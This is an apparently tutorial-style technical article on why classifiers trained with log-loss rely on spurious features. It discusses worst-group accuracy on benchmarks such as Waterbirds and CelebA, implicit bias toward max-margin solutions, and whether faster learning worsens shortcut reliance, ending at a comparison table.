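# Log-loss, Learning Speed and Reliance on Spurious Features in Classifiers

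## Classifiers, log-loss and spurious features

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a written comment, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers now are neural networks, which engineers usually train by adjusting the network's weights in many small steps to reduce its average loss on a set of labelled examples. The loss, usually log-loss, is a number that is small when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong.

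Neural network classifiers trained with log-loss work well on new inputs that resemble the training set. However, they often rely on features that merely accompanied the label in training, such as the scenery behind an animal, and make mistakes when those features change. Some explanations of this familiar fault focus on the data and others on the training procedure. A recent suggestion is that procedures that learn faster may make it worse.

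### Training on log-loss

Take two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A model with weights $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into a single number $f_\theta(x)$, and the sign of that number is its prediction. The margin of an example is the label times the output, $y f_\theta(x)$. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the output moves further onto the correct side of zero. Log-loss, which also goes by the names logistic loss and cross-entropy, depends on the margin alone:

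$$\ell(\text{margin}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\text{margin}}\right)$$

Suppose an example has label $-1$ and the model outputs $-2$. The margin is 2 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2})$, about 0.127. If the output were $+2$, the margin would be $-2$ and the loss about 2.127. An output of zero gives a loss of 0.693. The loss curve flattens quickly for positive margins. Raising the margin from 0 to 2 reduces the loss by about 0.57, while raising it from 5 to 7 reduces it by about 0.006. But the loss never reaches zero, so increasing the margin always reduces it.

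Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the weights that make the average loss on the training set as small as possible. "Risk" is the field's word for expected loss, and the training average stands in for it. With log-loss and $n$ examples, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(m_1) + \ell(m_2) + \dots + \ell(m_n)}{n}$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of example $i$ under the weights $\theta$.

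Gradient descent minimises the average log-loss by starting from random weights and repeating the update $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$, where the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and newer optimisers such as Adam and Muon transform the step before applying it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues named gradient-based minimisation of average log-loss "default ERM" in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023).

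Log-loss can have no minimum, which is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. A training set is linearly separable if some $w$ gives every example a positive margin. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that the average log-loss on such a set is above zero for every $w$ but tends to zero as $w$ grows longer in a separating direction. In the example above, doubling the weights doubles the margin from 2 to 4 and cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. There may also be infinitely many separating directions, and each of them can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

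So the training procedure, and not just the loss, determines which of the many classifiers that fit the data is learned. Its tendency towards some of these classifiers is called its implicit bias. For example, when gradient descent trains a linear model with log-loss on separable data, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, the smallest-norm classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Large neural networks similarly often have far more weights than training examples, and many settings of those weights fit the training set perfectly but give different predictions on other inputs.

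### Three datasets with a spurious feature

A spurious feature, which many papers call a shortcut, correlates with the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. A stable feature, or core feature, has a relation to the label that holds across settings. A stable feature is perfect if it determines the label. Three datasets have become standard for testing which of the two kinds of feature a model relies on.

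The first dataset, Waterbirds, is deliberately artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background, so the background is a strong but imperfect predictor of the label, whereas the bird predicts it perfectly. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

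CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to classify hair as blond or dark. Gender is the spurious feature. Here the imbalance was already in the photographs. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

CivilComments is a set of reader comments on online articles, some of which raters marked as toxic. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data, includes a version with labels for eight identities that a comment may mention, such as female, Muslim and Black. Classifiers tend to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. For example, one harmless comment begins "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing", and a classifier with this fault is more likely to flag it because it contains the word "Christian".

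Average accuracy almost completely hides a classifier's reliance on spurious features. A Waterbirds classifier that used only the background would score 95% on data with the training proportions, but 0% on waterbirds standing on land. Researchers therefore divide the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest group accuracy, called worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds and CelebA have four such groups. CivilComments has sixteen, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

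| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy in Puli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% | 72.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | 92.2% | 56.0% | 60.1% |

All figures are for ERM. The average and first worst-group columns come from Sagawa and colleagues for the two image datasets and from *WILDS* for the comments. Such gaps are still easy to find. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy on landbirds on land but 56.5% on waterbirds on land, and 44.0% on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity.

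The last two columns disagree, notably by 32 points on CelebA. Puli and colleagues tuned the step size and the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and kept the run with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Changing those two settings alone moved the CelebA result by more than 20 points. When they chose runs without looking at the groups, the CelebA figure fell to 57.5%. Results for "default ERM" therefore vary widely with tuning and run selection, so a comparison against one badly tuned run proves little.

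To see where the errors come from, Puli and colleagues split the examples into two groups. The shortcut group contains the examples that a classifier would get right if it saw only the spurious feature and made its best guess. The leftover group contains the rest. In Waterbirds, the shortcut group is the waterbirds on water and the landbirds on land, and the leftover group is the other 5% or so, roughly 240 training images. A model that relies on the background can easily fit the shortcut group but must fit the leftover group some other way.

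The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on Waterbirds classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on their worst group at test time. Much of what the networks had learned about the rare training images did not carry over to new ones.

Worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of spurious reliance, because a group can also score poorly when its examples are hard to classify or badly labelled. *WILDS* describes such a case in records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Accuracy differed widely by race and location, but training specifically on the worst-served groups did not shrink the differences, which the paper attributes to noisier data. Benchmarks also rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*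 (2024) found that the method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark, so a result on one of these datasets may not hold on the others.

### Informative and redundant spurious features

A model can rely on a spurious feature for two different reasons, and two toy datasets separate them. Both datasets add a colour to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

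In the original Coloured MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the labels are deliberately noisy, with a quarter being the opposite of what the digit implies. Colour is then assigned according to the noisy label, matching it 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. Shape alone can therefore predict the label with at most 75% accuracy, while colour alone achieves about 85%. Colour, the spurious feature, also adds information about the label even when shape, the stable feature, is known. If shape and colour point to the same label, that label is right about 94% of the time; if they conflict, the label suggested by colour is right about 65% of the time. A predictor that ignored colour would have to assign 75% probability to the label implied by shape in both cases, which would increase its log-loss.

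The best predictor for the training distribution therefore uses colour, and ERM learns to use it because ERM minimises training loss. Its accuracy was 87.4% in training but 17.1% on test data where the colours agree with the label only 10% of the time.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes the other version, in which the labels have no noise. Colour still correlates with the label in training, but the digit now determines the label by itself, so colour, the spurious feature, is redundant once the digit is known.

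Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the two situations partially and fully informative invariant features, "invariant" being their word for stable. Puli and colleagues show in one line why the distinction matters. Write $s(x)$ for the stable feature of an input. If it determines the label, then

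$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid s(x)) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid s(x)) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

The first and third steps hold because the rest of the input adds no information about the label once $s(x)$ is given. The second holds because the relation between a stable feature and the label is the same in both settings. So the best possible predictor on the training distribution ignores the spurious feature and is also the best possible predictor at test time. The argument still holds with some noise in the labels, provided that the noise is independent of the spurious feature.

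Most datasets with human labels are probably of the redundant kind. Ahuja and colleagues argue that they are, since people label a picture by looking at the object, though they may rely on the background in the rare picture that is too blurred. Waterbirds and CelebA fit this description well, but CivilComments fits it less well. Puli and colleagues concede that some of its labels are ambiguous, and if the mention of an identity swayed the raters, it would carry real information about the label.

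Classifiers rely on an informative spurious feature because the objective rewards using it. A better optimiser or more data from the same source will only make the classifier fit the training distribution more closely, which doesn't help when that distribution changes. Any remedy has to add something new, such as different data or an assumption about what stays constant between settings.

If a spurious feature is redundant, the information it adds can't explain why a classifier relies on it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) made this point against the theory of the time in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Most earlier accounts assumed that the stable feature was only partly predictive. Others assumed that both features were fully predictive and that the spurious one was simpler to learn. Neither assumption fits Waterbirds, where the bird predicts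 the label perfectly and the scenery is wrong one time in twenty. Yet networks trained on Waterbirds by ERM still rely on the scenery.

A small linear model shows that classifiers can fit the same training data while relying on the spurious feature to different degrees. Suppose the stable and spurious features each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and the stable one always equals the label. Weights of 2 on the stable feature and 0 on the spurious one give every example a margin of 2. Weights of 2 and 1 give a margin of 3 in the shortcut group, where the spurious feature matches the label, and 1 in the leftover group, where it doesn't. Both classifiers make no training errors, and scaling up the weights of either one sends its log-loss towards zero. But only the second classifier's output depends on the spurious feature, so a large enough change in that feature will flip its prediction.

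The loss approaches the same value for both classifiers in the long run, so the explanation has to come from how training picks between them. The data still matter. If the leftover group were as large as the shortcut group, the scenery would not predict the label and the problem would not arise. But once the data are fixed and a perfect feature is available, reliance on the redundant feature comes from the training procedure.

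Puli and colleagues blamed default ERM's tendency towards the max-margin solution and proposed different losses. They were not studying speed. Three years later, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, cited it in *To Use or not to Use Muon* as suggesting that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features. They took this as a reason to test Muon, an optimiser that has become popular because it trains quickly. The earlier result may not support that reading, since an example of a fast procedure going wrong does not show that its speed was the cause. It is still worth asking whether the procedure that makes learning fast also biases the solution towards spurious features.

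## What "faster learning" means for log-loss

One training procedure can be faster than another in at least four ways. It may need fewer steps to reach a given training loss, need fewer steps to reach a given accuracy, learn one feature sooner than another, or use less computing time. Faster learning could increase reliance on spurious features in some of these senses but not others.

These kinds of speed differed greatly in an experiment by Puli and colleagues. They trained a linear model with log-loss on 1,000 synthetic examples, in which a stable feature determined the label and a spurious feature matched it 90% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100% and training loss fell to around $10^{-9}$. But after 50,000 epochs (passes through the training set), accuracy was still below 50% on test data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

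### Confident errors

The usual argument that log-loss learns quickly concerns examples that the model gets confidently wrong. Suppose an example has margin $m$. The sigmoid function turns this into the probability that the model gives to the correct label, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. Log-loss equals $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\left(-\log p\right) = -(1-p)$$

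An obvious alternative is squared error on the same probability, which has the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dm}(1-p)^2 = -2p(1-p)^2$$

At a margin of $-4$, the correct label gets a probability of 0.018. The gradient of log-loss with respect to the output then has size 0.98, while that of squared error has size 0.035, about 28 times smaller. The squared-error gradient is smaller because it equals the log-loss gradient times $2p(1-p)$, where $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. This slope is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so changing the output hardly changes the probability, and squared error barely corrects the worst mistakes.

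One can also apply squared error to the raw output, without a sigmoid, and use the label ($+1$ or $-1$) as the target. The loss is then $(m-1)^2$. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin $m$ upwards, measured as minus the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$. A negative value means that training reduces the margin.

| Margin | Log-loss | Squared error on the probability | Squared error on the raw output |
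|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.0007 | 18 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0006 | −6 |

In a rough model where a single example's margin moves at a speed equal to the push, going from $-4$ to 0 takes 5.0 units of time with log-loss and 34.5 with squared error on the probability. Starting from $-8$, the times are 9.0 and about 1,500. With squared error on the raw output, the times from $-4$ and $-8$ are only 0.8 and 1.1, so the delay comes from the sigmoid rather than the squaring. The model simplifies real networks, where examples share weights and engineers choose a step size to suit the loss. But no single step size can make up for the sigmoid, because the slowdown depends on the margin.

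*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds the same slowdown with $K$ classes, where softmax replaces the sigmoid. In its simplified model, learning with squared error on the softmax probabilities is $\frac{K}{K-1}\,p(1-p)$ times as fast as learning with cross-entropy, the multi-class log-loss. For two classes, that factor is $2p(1-p)$, as above.

### Cross-entropy against squared error

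Some accounts treat this as a general rule, including a 2025 review, *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, which repeats the claim that cross-entropy trains neural networks faster than squared error does. An older but much broader comparison, *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020), supports only part of that claim. Hui and Belkin tried both losses on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, and squared error did as well or better on 22 of them. They applied squared error to the raw outputs because the softmax seemed to hinder optimisation. They also adjusted the step size and, for tasks with 42 or more classes, rescaled the squared error, but otherwise kept settings that other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy.

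On language tasks with two classes, the accuracy curves for squared error and cross-entropy looked similar. With 1,000 classes, squared error took longer to converge. The table gives four of the cases in which squared error trained for longer. It also shows the results for squared error when Hui and Belkin stopped training after as many epochs as cross-entropy had needed.

| Model and task | Classes | Length of training, cross-entropy / squared error | Error, cross-entropy | Error, squared error stopped early | Error, squared error in full |
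|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, matching paraphrases (MRPC) | 2 | 3 / 5 epochs | 17.9% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Recurrent network, speech (Librispeech) | 1,000 | 20 / 30 epochs | 10.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Transformer, speech (Librispeech) | 1,000 | 100 / 120 epochs | 9.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, images (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 112,590 / 168,885 steps | 23.9% | 24.0% | 23.8% |

Slower convergence did not always mean needing more steps to reach a given accuracy. On Librispeech, the recurrent network trained with squared error was ahead of the one trained with cross-entropy after 20 epochs and kept improving. ResNet-50 needed 50% more steps to finish training with squared error, but the two versions were only 0.1 points apart when cross-entropy training stopped. Cross-entropy had a clear advantage only with EfficientNet, another image network, which reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet with cross-entropy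 and 74.6% with squared error after the same number of steps.

Hui and Belkin also cite a 2015 analysis by Sangari and Sethares, in which squared error could reach the same precision as cross-entropy in half as many iterations of gradient descent. The analysis covered softmax regression, where the argument from confident errors should favour cross-entropy. Log-loss therefore has an advantage when the model starts out badly wrong and a sigmoid or softmax would otherwise flatten the gradient, but not for classifiers in general.

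None of these experiments measured spurious reliance, so they can't show whether the faster loss gave the worse solution, even when one loss was clearly faster. Squared error on raw outputs would be interesting to test for this, because it penalises margins above 1, much as margin-control losses penalise margins above their threshold.

### Larger steps

With log-loss, learning slows down once the model classifies every training example correctly. The gradient with respect to the margin $m$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, so each additional unit of margin takes almost three times as long as the last. For a single example and small fixed steps, the margin grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to that number.

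Several recent results avoid this by using larger steps. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data* (2023) demonstrates this on the Adult dataset, a standard two-class benchmark, after removing the examples that a linear model misclassified. With a fixed step size, the loss fell only polynomially. When the step size was increased in proportion to the fall in the loss, each step cut the loss by a roughly constant fraction, which was small because the margins in this dataset were tiny.

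Even a constant step size can speed up learning if it is large enough. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, summarise a 2024 result for logistic regression (a linear model with log-loss) in which the loss first jumps up and down and then falls steadily. After $T$ steps the loss can be as low as order $1/T^2$, and this speed-up requires the unstable phase. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, add a penalty on the size of the weights. Large steps then cut the number of steps needed from order $\kappa$ to order $\sqrt{\kappa}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. With $\kappa = 10{,}000$, that is roughly 100 steps instead of 10,000. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*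 (2026) gives a faster rate for separable data without a penalty. With a step size of $1/\epsilon$, the loss reaches $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only as a power of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

The speed-up is not guaranteed in adversarial training, which minimises the loss under the worst small perturbation of each input. Feng and Paudice proved that for any number of steps there is a dataset on which the loss stays above a fixed positive value, whatever constant step size the engineer chooses.

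Larger steps affect reliance on spurious features only if they also change the solution, and in theory they often don't. The penalised problem has only one minimum, so every step size that converges leads to the same classifier. When the data are separable and there is no penalty, Feng and Paudice report an earlier proof that gradient descent with any constant step size still approaches the max-margin direction, under some extra assumptions. Two runs could therefore reduce training loss at very different speeds and still end up relying on the spurious feature to the same degree.

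They might still differ if training stops early. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) cites work in which momentum or a suitable step-size schedule brings the margin close to its maximum sooner. If the max-margin solution relies on the spurious feature, such methods would make the classifier rely on it earlier in training without changing the solution it converges to.

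Large steps may have another effect in neural networks. Puli and colleagues compared two default ERM runs on CelebA, and the run with the larger step size and weight decay had better worst-group accuracy but higher training loss. Their explanation is that unstable optimisation stopped the margins from growing and so kept them similar in the shortcut and leftover groups. This fits a trade-off between loss reduction and robustness, but weight decay changed along with the step size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

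### Which feature grows first

The linear data of Puli and colleagues make it possible to calculate which feature the model picks up first. Each input is $x = [Bz,\ y,\ \delta]$. The stable feature is the label $y$ itself, the spurious feature $z$ equals $y$ with probability 0.9 and $-y$ otherwise, and $\delta$ is random noise. The constant $B = 10$ makes the spurious feature ten times as large as the stable one. The model's output is

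$$f(x) = w_z Bz + w_y y + w_\delta \cdot \delta$$

Start from zero weights and take one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Every margin is zero, so log-loss pushes each margin up with strength $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The two weights change by

$$\Delta w_z = \frac{\eta}{2}\, B\,\mathbb{E}[yz] = \frac{\eta}{2} \times 10 \times 0.8 = 4\eta, \qquad \Delta w_y = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[y^2] = 0.5\eta$$

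The average of $yz$ is 0.8 because the product is $+1$ for 90% of examples and $-1$ for the rest. The spurious weight therefore grows 8 times as fast as the stable one. The model multiplies that weight by $B$ again to compute the output, so the spurious feature now contributes $40\eta$ and the stable feature $0.5\eta$, a ratio of $0.8B^2 = 80$.

Ignoring the noise, which contributes little at this stage, the margin is now about $40.5\eta$ in the shortcut group and $-39.5\eta$ in the leftover group. The first step makes the model misclassify the leftover group, even though a perfect feature was available. The ratio of 80 holds only at the start, because the shortcut group's gradient shrinks as its margins grow.

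Any loss that depends only on the margin gives the same 80 to 1 head start, as long as its slope at zero isn't zero. The push at zero margin is 0.5 for log-loss, 0.25 for squared error on the probability and 2 for squared error on the raw output, but it multiplies both weight changes and so cancels in the ratio. The size of the features matters far more. With $B = 1$, the ratio would be 0.8, and the stable feature would grow faster.

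Puli and colleagues chose a large $B$ to reflect earlier evidence that models usually learn spurious features first, so the order of learning in their setting is an assumption about the data. That order also doesn't determine the final solution. Their margin-control losses also start with the 80 to 1 ratio, by the same calculation, but linear models trained with these losses reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs, whereas default ERM was still below chance after 100,000. Measured by the number of steps needed to reach a given test accuracy, log-loss was much slower here.

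### Computing time

The only computing times that Puli and colleagues report are minutes per epoch, on one type of graphics processor.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default ERM | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Margin control | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Just Train Twice | 6 | 80 | 120 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 8 | 180 | 360 |

The last two methods train two models. Just Train Twice trains one with default ERM, finds the examples that model gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training the second. Correct-n-Contrast uses the first model to guess the spurious feature, then trains the second to represent examples with the same label similarly even when the guesses differ. The extra time didn't always improve worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Correct-n-Contrast reached 68.0%, below the 70.8% of default ERM.

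Default ERM and margin control take the same time per epoch, presumably because computing the loss is a tiny part of running a network. But margin control has more settings to tune. Tuning one of its losses meant trying seven combinations of that loss's own settings for every choice of step size and weight decay, so the full search took more compute than the table shows. Minutes per epoch also don't measure how many epochs each loss needs.

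### How the speed claim entered the literature

The first version of the Muon paper by Dragutinović and colleagues, from February 2026, states the supposed trade-off most directly. It says that greater speed sometimes comes with a worse solution and cites Puli and colleagues as an example. According to the paper, their work suggests that the implicit bias of ERM with log-loss "leads to faster learning" but also to more reliance on spurious features.

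Supporting this claim would require training classifiers to the same accuracy with log-loss and with another loss, and finding that log-loss got there sooner but relied more on the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues report no such comparison in the main text or the appendix. They report that default ERM and margin control took equal time per epoch, and on the linear data, margin control was the one that reached high test accuracy quickly.

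The claim makes more sense as a claim about the spurious feature than about log-loss. A large spurious feature lets the model reduce its loss quickly at first. It also lets small weights produce large margins, which is why a preference for the max-margin solution can favour it. The two papers share an author, so the sentence may be shorthand for this. If so, the scale of the data causes both the quick start and the spurious reliance. The quick start doesn't require the reliance, since training with margin control gives the spurious feature the same initial advantage but ends without the reliance.

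Muon is popular for another kind of speed. Dragutinović and colleagues describe it as reaching a given validation loss (the loss on held-out data) in less wall-clock time. Muon and SGD can train on exactly the same log-loss, so comparing loss functions, even with proper timing, would reveal little about the effect of choosing one optimizer over the other. The case that Muon's speed brings more reliance on spurious features has to rest on Dragutinović and colleagues' own theory and experiments.

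## Why log-loss can prefer a spurious feature to a perfect one

Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on spurious features to the solution that training reaches rather than the speed of training. When a perfect stable feature makes the training data separable, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights for its margin. If the spurious feature is large and the model can memorise the training examples it misclassifies, the classifier with the smallest weights may mostly ignore the stable feature.

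The claim about gradient descent is a theorem. The claim about the smallest weights depends on the data, and it needs much more checking.

### Why gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when gradient descent trains a linear model on separable data, the weights after $t$ steps have the form

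$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution. For almost every dataset the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded, so the first term eventually outgrows it and the weights point in the direction of $\hat{w}$. The theorem requires a small enough constant step size and a smooth, decreasing loss whose slope shrinks exponentially at large margins, as the slope of log-loss does. The starting weights can be anything.

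The exponential tail makes training concentrate on the examples with the smallest margins. At large margins, an example pushes on the weights with a strength of about $e^{-\text{margin}}$. Suppose the weights have settled into a direction that gives one example a margin of 1 per unit of weight length and another a margin of 2. When the weights have length 5, the first example pushes about 150 times as hard as the second. At length 10, it pushes about 22,000 times as hard. From then on, almost every update is a weighted sum of the examples with the smallest margins, known as support vectors, so the weights increasingly consist of such a sum too. A classifier that is a sum of its support vectors with non-negative coefficients satisfies the conditions for having the smallest norm at its margin.

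This takes a very long time. The loss falls as $1/t$, but the distance between the direction of the weights and the max-margin direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Halving that distance means doubling $\log t$, so a run of 50,000 steps would have to continue to about 2.5 billion. Soudry and colleagues saw this slow convergence as a reason to keep training after the loss is tiny, because the margin may still be improving. When a spurious feature is available, whether further convergence helps depends on the max-margin solution.

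### When the spurious feature makes the weights smaller

Puli and colleagues use inputs of the form $x = [Bz,\ y,\ \delta]$, where $Bz$ is the spurious feature, $y$ is the stable feature, and $\delta$ is noise made up of $d-2$ independent standard normal coordinates. The noise carries no information about the label, but it makes each example recognisable, and the argument fails without it.

Without noise, if the spurious feature adds $m$ to the margin of every example in the shortcut group, it subtracts $m$ from every margin in the leftover group, and only a larger stable weight can make up the loss. Using the spurious feature therefore increases the norm for no benefit. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that on noise-free data the max-margin solution ignores the spurious feature, however strongly it correlates with the label. Ahuja and colleagues had likewise concluded that default ERM learns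 only the stable feature. Puli and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the lack of noise coordinates in Ahuja and colleagues' analysis.

Noise gives the model another way to fit the leftover group. Let that group have $k$ examples, and set the weights on the noise coordinates to

$$w_e = \gamma \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{leftover}} y_i \delta_i$$

The sum contains each leftover example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about $d$, so these weights raise every leftover margin by about $\gamma d$. They change the margins in the shortcut group only by random amounts of typical size $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. If $d$ is much larger than $k$, the model can memorise the leftover group while barely changing the shortcut group's margins.

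The price of doing so is easy to estimate if one ignores the random amounts. Let the spurious feature contribute $m$ to the margin in the shortcut group and the stable feature $1-m$, so that these margins equal 1. In the leftover group the two features together give $1-2m$, and the noise has to supply the missing $2m$, which requires $\gamma = 2m/d$. The squared norm of the weights is then

$$\underbrace{(1-m)^2}_{\text{stable}} + \underbrace{\frac{m^2}{B^2}}_{\text{spurious}} + \underbrace{\frac{4km^2}{d}}_{\text{noise}} = (1-m)^2 + c\,m^2, \qquad c = \frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

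and it is smallest at $m = 1/(1+c)$. The spurious feature contributes more than the stable one whenever $c$ is below 1. With $B = 10$, this happens when $d$ is more than about four times the size of the leftover group.

With 20 leftover examples, $d = 800$ and $B = 10$, we get $c = 0.11$ and $m \approx 0.90$. The max-margin solution has a squared norm of about 0.10, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the stable feature, so it relies mostly on the spurious feature even though the stable one is perfect. It fits the leftover examples in the training set by memorising their noise, but this doesn't help with new leftover examples, where the average margin is $1 - 2m$, or about $-0.8$.

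With 100 leftover examples and $d = 300$, however, $c = 1.34$ and $m$ is about 0.43, so the stable feature contributes more. Puli and colleagues use roughly these sizes in the experiment that illustrates their argument.

### The theorem and how far it reaches

Their Theorem 1 makes the comparison rigorous. Write $w^*$ for the max-margin solution on $n$ training examples, $w^*_z$ for its weight on the spurious coordinate and $w^*_y$ for its weight on the stable one. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ over the training data,

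$$B w^*_z > w^*_y$$

provided that

- $n > N_0$;
- the leftover group has fewer than $n/10$ examples;
- $d \geq C_1 k \log(3n)$, so there is enough noise to memorise with;
- $B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$, so the spurious feature is large enough.

The inequality means that the spurious feature contributes more to the output than the stable one. New examples in the leftover group then have a negative average margin, so accuracy on them is at most 50%.

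The condition on $B$ is stricter than the rough formula suggests. With very many noise coordinates, memorising needs such small weights that a classifier relying on the stable feature can also memorise to reduce the overall size of its weights. The spurious feature must therefore need even smaller weights.

The proof compares two quantities. The first is a lower bound on the norm of any classifier that relies on the stable feature at least as much as on the spurious one. The second is the norm of a specific classifier that gives the stable feature no weight and fits the data with the spurious feature and memorised noise. Puli and colleagues show that the second is smaller, but their bounds on the squared norms are close, at about $6.7k/d$ and $6k/d$ before allowing for random fluctuations, so the proof only works if the fluctuations are below 1%.

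This makes $C_1$ enormous. With the values from the appendix, $C_1$ is about 5.6 million and $C_2$ is about 0.69. With 1,000 examples and 100 in the leftover group, the theorem would require more than four billion coordinates, while the experiment has 300.

A corollary addresses overparameterisation, meaning more weights than training examples, which many researchers had blamed for spurious reliance. If $d = \tau n$ for some $\tau$ below 1, the conclusion still holds as long as the leftover group's share of the examples, $k/n$, is below 10% and also below $\tau / (C_1 \log 3n)$. So overparameterisation isn't necessary. But with the proof's value of $C_1$, the corollary applies only to datasets of more than 100 million examples, and at the smallest such size it allows only one leftover example. The permitted share of leftover examples also shrinks as the dataset grows. This is enough for an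 existence proof, but it doesn't establish that the same thing happens in datasets of ordinary size. The rough formula suggests that it can, since the case with 20 leftover examples and $d = 800$ has fewer weights than examples if $n$ is 1,000.

### Does the experiment show the limit or unfinished training?

In Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, with $d = 300$, test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 epochs. It was about 90% in the shortcut group, a tenth of the test data, and 30% in the leftover group. Yet the training loss in the leftover group approached zero, so the model had memorised that group's training examples.

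The two group accuracies show how much the model relied on each feature. On new examples, the noise adds a normally distributed amount to the margin, so an accuracy of 90% means the average margin is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, and 30% means it is 0.52 below. The stable feature contributes half the sum of 1.28 and −0.52, which is 0.38, and the spurious feature contributes half their difference, which is 0.90. The spurious share of the total is about 0.70, well above the 0.43 that the rough formula gives for the max-margin solution.

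The value of 0.43 is too high because it ignores the fluctuations. At that value, the memorised noise typically changes the margins in the shortcut group by about 0.5, which would push the margins of around 20 of the 900 examples below zero. Correcting these examples takes extra weight, while a classifier that uses only the stable feature doesn't have this problem.

A more exact calculation is possible. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, describe a line of work that uses a result called the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to calculate the errors of max-margin classifiers when $n$ and $d$ are both large. Here it implies that noise weights of length $r$ can add at least $a_i$ to the margin of every example $i$ when

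$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{a_i}{r} + g\right)^2\right] \leq d - 2$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable. Minimising the squared norm under this condition gives the table below, for $n = 1{,}000$ and $B = 10$. The spurious share is the spurious feature's part of the two features' combined contribution, and the test data are again 10% shortcut group.

| Leftover examples | $d$ | Spurious share, rough formula | Spurious share with fluctuations | Calculated test accuracy | Test accuracy in Puli and colleagues |
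|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 10% | no such run |
| 100 | 800 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 51% | about 50%, with weight decay |
| 100 | 300 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 100% | below 40% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.33 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

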